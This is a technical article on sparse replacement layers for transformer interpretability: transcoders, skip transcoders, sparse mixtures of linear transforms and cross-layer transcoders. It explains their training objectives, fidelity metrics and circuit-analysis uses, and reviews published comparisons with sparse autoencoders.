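# Sparse replacement layers for attention and MLP computation in transformers

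## Transformer layers, sparse features and the tests of a replacement

A sparse replacement layer is a wide neural-network module that researchers train to produce the same output as one module of an existing transformer when given the same input. Only a small part of the replacement is active on any one input. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, compute with long lists of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Researchers hope the few active parts of a replacement can both reproduce the original module's output and make its computation understandable. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a network's activations and weights to work out how it produces its outputs.

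The best-known sparse replacement layer, the transcoder, replaces one MLP, the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLPs of a model with one connected set of parts. For attention, which moves information between words, researchers have tried multitoken transcoders and low-rank sparse attention. Swapping such layers into a model produces a replacement model. Researchers then have to test which components it captures well, how closely it follows the original, and whether it offers anything that an older tool, the sparse autoencoder, does not.

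### One transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ takes two steps:

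$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream at all token positions as it enters the layer. The formulas omit layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each module. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP modules run in parallel, so the MLP also takes $h_{\ell-1}$ as input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

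Every module only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the token embedding plus the sum of all attention and MLP outputs. A researcher can therefore replace one term of the sum without changing the rest of the model's weights.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side, each adding its own output. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_t$ for the stream at the position where the head writes, and $x_s$ for the stream at that position or an earlier one. The head computes

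$$A_{t,s}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\left(\frac{x_t^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_OW_V\,x_s$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's internal width. The weights $A_{t,s}$ are positive and sum to one over the source positions. The matrices come in two pairs. $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ belongs to the QK circuit, which determines how much position $t$ attends to position $s$. $W_OW_V$ belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves once it attends there.

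An example from Elhage and colleagues shows how separate the QK and OV circuits are. Suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The QK circuit directs attention from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the OV circuit then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. Since the OV circuit takes only the source token as input, the head must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at".

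The split also lets researchers record the attention weights on a prompt and hold them fixed. Each head then becomes a linear function of the residual stream, which is far easier to trace, but the analysis does not explain why the head attended where it did.

The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i+b_2$$

The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each hidden unit $i$ is a neuron with activation $a_i$. It adds $a_i w_i$ to the stream, where the direction $w_i$ is a column of $W_2$. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which the activation is $a_i=\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two linear projections of the input (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*).

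### Neurons, superposition and dictionaries

In this form an MLP is already a list of directions with coefficients, but it is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we learn little from knowing that it is active. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way. It has no neurons, and no operation singles out its coordinate axes, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

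The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues define in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) as the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents with its own direction. A space of $n$ dimensions can have only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that far fewer features are active at a time than there are neurons, and that there are far fewer neurons than features.

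Their smallest example has five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Each feature is measured by projecting the vector onto its direction. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the projections are 1.00 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far features. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, each has a projection of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, has 0.62. The same filter then leaves only feature 2. The scheme therefore works as long as features are rarely active at once, which is why accounts of superposition always assume sparsity.

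Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can have another cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens remain equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for two of the four, two tokens remain equally likely in either state, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neurons are a better unit of analysis than most of the field assumes.

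Whatever the cause, the common response is a sparse dictionary. One looks for a large set of directions, many more than there are dimensions, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates any given activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this search with sparse dictionary learning, a problem with a long history outside language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it approximately with a small network. It reads an activation vector $v$, computes feature activations $z$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

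$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}v+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature writes.

### Two training targets

A basic sparse replacement layer $R$ for a module $M$ can have exactly this architecture. What changes is the vector that it has to match. With $x$ for the module's input, the two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SAE}}=\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

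$$\mathcal L_{\text{replacement}}=\lVert M(x)-R(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

An SAE must reconstruct its input, whereas a replacement layer must compute the module's output from the input $x$. For an MLP, $x$ is the residual stream at one position. For attention, $x$ must also include the earlier positions, because the output depends on them.

The second term in both losses keeps most features inactive. It penalises the sum of the activations rather than the number of active features, because that number has a zero gradient almost everywhere. The penalty also causes shrinkage, where features activate more weakly than they should because smaller activations reduce the penalty. Two popular variants avoid shrinkage. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and drops the penalty, while JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold below which it is off.

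Researchers have placed SAEs on the residual stream, on MLP outputs and on attention outputs, and Bricken and colleagues placed theirs on the hidden neurons of an MLP. In none of these places does the SAE compute what the module computes. An SAE on an MLP's output takes that output as its input, so the MLP still has to run. An SAE on an attention output shows what arrived at a position, but does not show where it came from or why the heads attended there. An SAE on the residual stream reads a sum over all the layers so far, so it cannot distinguish what the last layer has just computed from what an early layer wrote and later layers left unchanged.

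Dunefsky and colleagues explain why it is not enough to train one SAE before the MLP and another after it, and then connect their features. The path between two features runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. If a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP turns on a later feature in one sentence, that does not show whether it would do so in other sentences, or whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect. Averaging over many inputs gives a general figure but loses what happened in the original sentence. A replacement layer has no neurons in the middle, and its features read the module's input and write to its output through fixed weights.

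That is the argument for replacement layers, but a replacement layer's account of how the MLP works can be wrong. An SAE doesn't carry this risk because it contains no such account.

### Reconstruction and behaviour

The cheapest test compares vectors. Run text through the original model, feed each module's true input to its replacement, and compare outputs. The standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained,

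$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

with $y$ the true output, $\hat y$ the replacement's and $\bar y$ the average output. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always answering with the average. The score means little without L0, the average number of features active per token, because a layer can nearly always buy accuracy with more active features. A layer with an FVU of 0.15 at an L0 of 200 is not obviously better than one with 0.20 at an L0 of 20.

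FVU also depends on the target. Suppose the residual stream has twenty times the variance of one MLP's output. An SAE on the stream with an FVU of 0.05 then leaves as much variance unexplained as the MLP's entire output contains. Its lower FVU therefore does not show that it is more accurate than a transcoder with an FVU of 0.15 on the MLP's output.

The more basic weakness is that FVU weighs every direction by its variance, whether or not later layers use it. Tests of behaviour deal with this by putting the replacement into the model and looking at the predictions. Three measures are common:

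- Loss increase is the rise in the model's average next-token loss on a body of text after the swap. Dunefsky and colleagues measure fidelity this way. Its reference point is the text, so a replacement that does worse on some tokens and better on others can show little increase while predicting quite differently from the original.
- KL divergence compares the original's next-token probabilities $p$ with the replacement model's $q$, as $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero only if the two agree on every token.
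- Top-1 agreement is how often both models rank the same token first.

The KL divergence can be small even when the top tokens differ, and large even when they agree. For example, if $p=(0.48,\,0.47,\,0.05)$ and $q=(0.47,\,0.48,\,0.05)$, the top tokens differ but the divergence is only 0.0002. If $p=(0.90,\,0.05,\,0.05)$ and $q=(0.50,\,0.30,\,0.20)$, the top tokens agree but the divergence is 0.37.

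A test's results depend heavily on whether it replaces one layer or all of them. Replacement layers are trained on the original model's activations, and a layer replaced alone still receives these as input because every other module is the original. When all layers are replaced, each one after the first receives activations that earlier replacements have altered, which it was not trained on.

A hypothetical three-layer model shows how bad this can get. Its stream holds two numbers. The first starts at $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. Layers 1 and 2 each read the first number and add its current value to it, so $+1$ becomes $+2$ and then $+4$, and $-1$ becomes $-2$ and then $-4$. Layer 3 computes $10\times\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{first number}-3.7)$ and writes the result into the second number, which is token A's score. Token B always scores 0.5. The model therefore predicts A when the first number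 starts at $+1$ and B when it starts at $-1$.

Now let the replacements for layers 1 and 2 return 90% of the right amount. Each has an FVU of 0.01, which looks excellent. Let the replacement for layer 3 be perfect. Starting from $+1$:

| Layers swapped | First number entering layer 3 | Score of A | Probability of A | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0 | A |
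| Layer 1 only | 3.80 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.24 | A |
| Layer 2 only | 3.80 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.24 | A |
| All three | 3.61 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 | B |

Each replacement preserves the top token when used alone. When all are used together, the model predicts B for both inputs, so top-1 agreement is 50%, although the stream entering layer 3 still has an FVU of about 0.01. This happens because the original model clears a threshold by only a small margin and the two errors point in the same direction. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, and later layers in a real model may absorb some of the error. The combined damage therefore can't be calculated from the per-layer scores and has to be measured by running the model with all the replacements in place.

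A researcher can hide this problem on any one prompt by recording how much each replacement missed, here 0.1 and 0.2, and adding those amounts back as error nodes. The first number then returns to 4 and the prediction returns to A. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, however poor the sparse layers are.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

A replacement may pass both kinds of test and still be wrong about how the original works. Mechanistic faithfulness is the further requirement that it reach its output by the same intermediate steps as the original. Suppose an MLP writes a certain direction whenever property $a$ is present in its input, and $a$ always occurs together with another property $b$ in the available text. A replacement feature that writes the same direction whenever $b$ is present will have an FVU of zero and change no predictions on that text. But if the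 residual stream is edited to remove $a$ and keep $b$, the replacement will still write the direction when the original no longer does.

Such interventions are the most direct check, provided the researcher makes the same change in the original model. Switching off a feature inside the replacement and watching the prediction change only confirms how the replacement works. Shabalin and Piotrowski use another check, comparing Jacobians, the matrices that record how each output number responds to a small change in each input number. Two functions can agree closely on every input in a dataset and still have different slopes there, and a different slope suggests that the replacement depends on its input differently from the original.

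Both checks are partial. Matching slopes don't show that the replacement and the original respond alike to larger changes in the input, and two procedures can compute the same function on all inputs by different steps. For example, a table of sums and the schoolbook method of carrying digits give the same answers. Nobody knows the true steps inside a large language model to compare a replacement against, so some researchers use toy models whose mechanism they know in advance.

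## Transcoders for single MLP layers in GPT-2 and Pythia

Researchers had suggested training a sparse network to imitate an MLP before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study the idea in detail. They also used it to develop a method for analysing circuits, the parts of a model that produce particular behaviours. They worked with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and two models from Pythia, an open family made for research.

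Their transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, only much wider than the original and mostly inactive:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}=\sum_i z_i\,d_i+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector $e_i$, the direction that feature $i$ reads from the residual stream. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector $d_i$, the direction it writes. Training minimises the replacement loss given above, the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse match. Each transcoder had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, which for GPT-2 small is 24,576 features, compared with 3,072 neurons in the original MLP. Training used 60 million tokens of web text and took from half an hour for GPT-2 small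 to three and a half hours for the largest model on a single GPU.

### The effect of one feature on another

Take feature $j$ of the transcoder in layer $m$. While it is active, its activation is $e_j\cdot x+b_j$, where $x$ is the residual stream entering that layer's MLP. The stream is the token embedding plus everything the earlier modules wrote, so the dot product splits into one term per module. The MLP of an earlier layer $\ell$ contributes $e_j\cdot\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)$. Put the transcoder in place of that MLP, leave out the constant bias, and the term splits again:

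$$e_j\cdot \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)\;\approx\;\sum_i \underbrace{z_i(x_\ell)}_{\text{input-dependent}}\;\underbrace{(d_i\cdot e_j)}_{\text{input-invariant}}$$

The contribution of earlier feature $i$ is its activation on this input times a number that is fixed after training. With a pair of SAEs on either side of the MLP, there is no such number.

The fixed factor can show what a feature responds to in general, not just in one sentence. In GPT-2 small, the strongest fixed connections to one layer-6 feature come from two layer-0 features, one that responds to pieces of Eastern European surnames such as "kowski" and "chenko" and another that responds to English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". A researcher can conclude that the layer-6 feature concerns surnames in general without running the model on any text. The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying $e_j$ by the embedding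 of every token in the vocabulary gives a list of how strongly each token would directly drive the feature, which Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding.

The invariant factor covers only the direct path between two features. An indirect path through an intermediate feature depends on whether that feature is active. Layer normalisation's rescaling also varies with the input, but the method treats it as a constant measured on the prompt. Finally, so many features share so few dimensions that most pairs have a nonzero dot product, and two features may have a large one even if they never occur in the same text.

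### Paths through attention heads

Features also affect later positions, through attention. Suppose a head attends from position $t$ to position $s$ with weight $A_{t,s}$, and write $W_{OV}$ for $W_OW_V$. Its contribution to feature $j$ at position $t$ is

$$A_{t,s}\;e_j\cdot(W_{OV}\,x_s)=A_{t,s}\,(W_{OV}^{\top}e_j)\cdot x_s$$

The vector $W_{OV}^{\top}e_j$ therefore acts as an encoder vector at the earlier position. A feature $i$ active there contributes $A_{t,s}\,z_i\,(d_i\cdot W_{OV}^{\top}e_j)$, where $A_{t,s}$ and $z_i$ depend on the prompt and the dot product is again fixed.

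A made-up example with a two-dimensional stream shows both kinds of edge. Let the earlier feature write $d=(1,2)$ and the later one read $e=(3,-1)$, and let the earlier feature have an activation of 4. If both are at the same position, the fixed factor is $1\cdot3+2\cdot(-1)=1$ and the contribution is $4\times1=4$. Now put the earlier feature at an earlier position, with a head between them for which

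$$W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}\,d=(2,\;0.5)$$

The fixed factor is $2\cdot3+0.5\cdot(-1)=5.5$. With an activation of 4 and an attention weight of 0.2, the contribution is $4\times0.2\times5.5=4.4$. On another prompt, the activation might be 1 and the attention weight 0.9, and the same fixed factor would give $1\times0.9\times5.5=4.95$.

To find a whole circuit, the method starts from one active feature on one prompt and computes how much each earlier feature, attention head and token embedding contributes to it. It keeps the few largest contributors, repeats the calculation from each of them, and merges the resulting paths into a graph. Error nodes can account for what the transcoders miss. The method holds the attention weights fixed at their observed values, so the graph leaves out the QK circuits.

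### Comparison with SAEs on the MLP

These benefits depend on the transcoder being a good copy of the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs with a range of values for $\lambda$ on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They put each one into its model and measured the average loss on 3.2 million tokens. At equal L0, transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. However, the setup favored transcoders because, to save compute, the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs.

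For interpretability, they drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and with nearly equal L0 and loss. This SAE read the MLP's input, so that both sets of features responded to the same vectors. A human rater looked at the text that activated each feature most, without knowing which set it came from:

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
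| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

With only 50 features each, the difference between 41 and 38 is negligible. The last row is more interesting because, without the single-token features, 35 interpretable features remain for the transcoder and 22 for the SAE. This result also comes from one layer of one model.

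### Nine features interpreted blind

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. This invites confirmation bias, because a researcher who already has an interpretation can look for a circuit that matches it. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tried to interpret nine randomly chosen features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small from circuits alone. They could use activations, connections and de-embeddings, but could not see the text of any prompt until they had committed to a guess. For seven of the nine features, they also ruled out information about which layer-0 features were active on a prompt, because it nearly reveals the tokens.

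Feature 355 is an example of such an inference. On one prompt it was strongly active at position 37, and the largest contributions from that position came from layer-0 features whose de-embeddings were all variants of a semicolon. Position 36 contributed through a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967, position 35 through the surname feature, and position 31 through a feature for opening parentheses. The guess was that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and its top examples confirmed this.

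The researchers graded five of their guesses as right, two as mostly right and two as failures. In one of the five, they correctly predicted that the feature would be largely uninterpretable. They failed on a feature for scientific subjects, which they took to be about biology only, and on one that depended heavily on earlier words in the sentence. Connections through attention heads were generally harder to interpret than those from the current token.

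Two of the nine also show how well the transcoders approximate the original MLPs when several are replaced at once. The citation feature's activation on a short test prompt falls from 12.5 in the original model to 4.9 when transcoders replace all the earlier MLPs. Another feature responds to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its activation is 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With the earlier MLPs replaced, the two values are 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders preserved the response to the word but lost most of the grammatical distinction, and a circuit built from them would not capture it either.

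### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to continuations above 37. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to a circuit in which the layer 10 MLP is important, and examined that MLP neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues later analysed the same MLP with a transcoder, using all 100 prompts with start years from 1700 to 1799.

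The layer-10 features that varied most across the prompts received their input through one attention head in layer 9, which agrees with the original study. That path started at layer-0 features for two-digit numbers. In the fixed weights alone, the strongest connections through this head also led to features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance.

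The researchers then compared the inputs that activate each main feature with the feature's effect on the predictions. Each feature responds most to start years in a certain range, raises the scores of later years and lowers those of earlier ones. A few overlapping features of this kind are enough to approximate "greater than" without any unit that compares two numbers.

They also tested how many features or neurons the behaviour requires. They measured performance as the probability of all years above the start year minus the probability of the rest, averaged over the prompts. They ranked features and neurons by variance, kept the top $k$ and set the others to zero. For $k$ below 24, transcoder features performed better than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop. That feature raises the scores of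 all years about equally, and removing it reversed the drop.

Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP on this task. The experiment shows that the transcoder gives a much shorter description than the neurons do, but the original MLP may still compute its answer by adding up the outputs of many neurons that do not correspond to ranges of years.

### Gemma Scope's opposite result

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) soon provided a counterexample to the claim that transcoders have no disadvantages compared with SAEs. The release included more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and one set of transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did, in MLPs throughout the model.

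Lieberum and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

- Transcoders may not carry over to larger models or newer architectures as well as SAEs do. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, for instance, and GPT-2 small does not.
- The JumpReLU activation function, which they used for both, may help SAEs more than transcoders.
- There may be a mistake in their implementation of transcoders, or in the SAEs of Dunefsky and colleagues.
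- Other improvements in training may favour SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and none of the usual remedies for dead features, which are features that stop activating altogether.

There is also reason to expect this result. An SAE on the MLP's output is given the activations it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to compute them from the MLP's input. If both are well trained, a transcoder that only matches the SAE has still done the harder task. On this view, the earlier tie came partly from weak SAEs.

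### Skip transcoders

One specific difficulty for transcoders comes from sparsity itself. As long as the set of active features stays the same, a transcoder responds to small changes in its input through the matrix

$$J_{\text{TC}}=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top}$$

whose rank is at most the number of active features. Pythia-160M has a stream of 768 dimensions. With 32 active features, a small change to the input along any of at least 736 independent directions leaves the transcoder's output exactly as it was. The original MLP has no such limit and usually responds to changes in many more directions.

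Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path from input to output to make up for this:

$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2$$

Training starts with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the average MLP output, so the skip transcoder initially outputs that average for every input. $W_{\text{skip}}$ adds only about 1% to the parameters of a transcoder with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M. It learns the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the sparse features can specialise in the rest. A skip connection would not work in an SAE, because a linear path from input to output would learn to copy the vector and leave nothing for the features to reconstruct.

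Paulo and colleagues report these percentage increases in loss after replacing an MLP's output:

| Model | Features | Active | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

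The plain transcoders also do worse than the SAEs here, and Pythia's MLPs are not gated, so a modern architecture cannot fully explain the Gemma Scope result. Better SAE training seems a more likely explanation. Paulo and colleagues used TopK and trained on 8 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues. The plain transcoder's loss also rises when the number of active features doubles, which suggests that its training was not entirely reliable. Skip transcoders beat the SAEs in every row, including on Gemma 2 2B, but they also use a dense matrix that is active on every token and does not count towards L0.

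The skip matrix is the drawback of this design, since it has no sparse features to interpret. Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to later work, but they expect it to do little harm to circuit analysis. The algebra supports this expectation, because an earlier feature that writes $d_i$ affects a later one through a skip path by $z_i\,(e_j\cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$, where the second factor is still fixed. However, the number of paths grows quickly. Five skip transcoders between two features give 32 linear routes at the same position, because each skip connection can be taken or bypassed.

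Even a loss increase below 1% can correspond to a large difference in training. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) put a skip transcoder with 32 active features into the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. The loss rose to roughly that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. They call this estimate imprecise because loss on their prompts does not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next.

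Paulo and Belrose then tested whether short written explanations of the features could replace the encoder. One language model wrote a sentence about each feature, and another used that sentence and the text to predict the feature's activation. When they used these predictions for all the features, the loss was about the same as with the MLP's output set to zero, because the explanations were too vague. Only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active, but a predictor that wrongly marks just 1% of them as active turns on more than 300, and the actual error rate was closer to 20%. A feature can seem clear from its top examples and still have no description that specifies when it is inactive.

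Google DeepMind continued to train transcoders after its discouraging result. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* justifies the transcoders by their use in circuit analysis, because direct connections between transcoder features become linear once the attention patterns are frozen. For the 4-billion-parameter chat model, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists transcoders or skip transcoders in many widths and sparsity levels at four layers, and fewer options at all the other layers.

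### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A skip transcoder uses the same linear map on every token. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, published in 2025 by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a preliminary method called a MOLT, which has many linear maps but uses only a few at a time. The researchers argue that transcoders break a computation into too many tiny pieces. In earlier work on addition, they had found transcoder features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for 6 + 9 ending in 5. Such a table may be accurate, but it misses any structure that lets the original model treat all the digits alike, and a complete table for a large model would need an astronomical number of features.

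A MOLT replaces the MLP with

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

The dot product $e_t\cdot x$ determines how active transform $t$ is, much as the dot product with an encoder vector does for a transcoder feature. The transform then applies the matrix $U_tV_t$ to the input, whereas a feature writes in a fixed direction. Suppose an MLP maps each country to its capital. A transcoder would need a separate feature for each pair, such as France and Paris or Japan and Tokyo, while a single transform could in principle map every country's direction to that of its capital. The transforms are again trained to imitate the MLP's output, with a sparsity penalty on each transform's activation multiplied by the size of its matrix.

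Full matrices would take too many parameters, so each $U_tV_t$ has low rank. The best mixture that Lindsey and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Haiku uses five ranks, from 512 down to 32, and the number of transforms doubles each time the rank halves. The smallest such mixture has one transform at rank 512 and 16 at rank 32, for a total of 31 transforms with about as many parameters as 2,560 transcoder features. Oldfield and colleagues independently developed a similar design, the mixture of decoders, in which the matrices share parameters so that they can keep full rank.

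On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had both lower error and lower L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The transcoders' results were levelling off at the largest size, about 10 million features, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning may be the cause. L0 favors MOLTs in this comparison because an active transform of rank 512 counts as one unit. That transform has as many parameters as 512 transcoder features, so there is correspondingly more for a person to interpret.

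The results on mechanistic faithfulness are harder to attribute to the counting method. Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of each replacement with those of the original MLP in a different model, which had 18 layers. At the same L0, MOLTs matched the original Jacobians substantially better than transcoders did. The transcoders' match worsened as they grew larger, while the MOLTs' match was more stable. The rank limit explains at least part of the difference, since a few active transforms can respond to changes in hundreds of directions. Evidently, a larger transcoder can predict the MLP's output more accurately but respond to changes less like the MLP does, and measuring reconstruction error would not reveal this.

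Interpreting a transform takes more work than interpreting a feature. It is about as easy to tell when a transform is active as when a transcoder feature is. One transform responds to full stops, for example, and another to Spanish text. To find out what a transform does, the researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of SAE features that the transform connects most strongly. Interference between features made these raw weights hard to interpret. They had more success with attribution graphs for single prompts, in which they labelled each edge with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed recognisable operations in these graphs. Many other edges ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is", and in one case a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform for France, which is hardly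 more general than a lookup-table entry.

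## A cross-layer transcoder for all the MLPs of an 18-layer model

Following a computation through a whole model requires a replacement for every MLP. Training one transcoder per layer provides this, but the resulting circuits tend to be long and repetitive. In GPT-2, Pythia and several other models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Each module normalises the stream before reading it, so information from early layers fades unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders therefore learn features for the same thing in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

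Their alternative is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which one feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT reduces the whole chain to features in layer 1. The Anthropic team trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model called 18L and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Architecture and cost

A CLT has one encoder per layer and a separate decoder for every layer to which that layer's features can write. With $x^\ell$ for the input to the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for its true output, the CLT computes

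$$z^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}z^{\ell'}$$

A layer-3 feature in an 18-layer model has one encoder vector, one activation and 16 decoder vectors, for layers 3 to 18. It can write a different direction to each layer, but always in proportion to the same activation. The reconstruction for layer 10 sums contributions from the features of layers 1 to 10, so all the layers have to train together. The loss is

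$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^\ell-y^\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,z_i^\ell\right)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The norm is there because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer. The tanh function levels off quickly. If the expression in the brackets is 1, the penalty is 0.76; if it is 3, the penalty is 0.995, and it can never exceed 1. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features, and a strongly active feature incurs nearly the same penalty whether it writes to one layer or to fifteen. This favours features that write to many layers, even where the original MLPs work out the same information in several steps.

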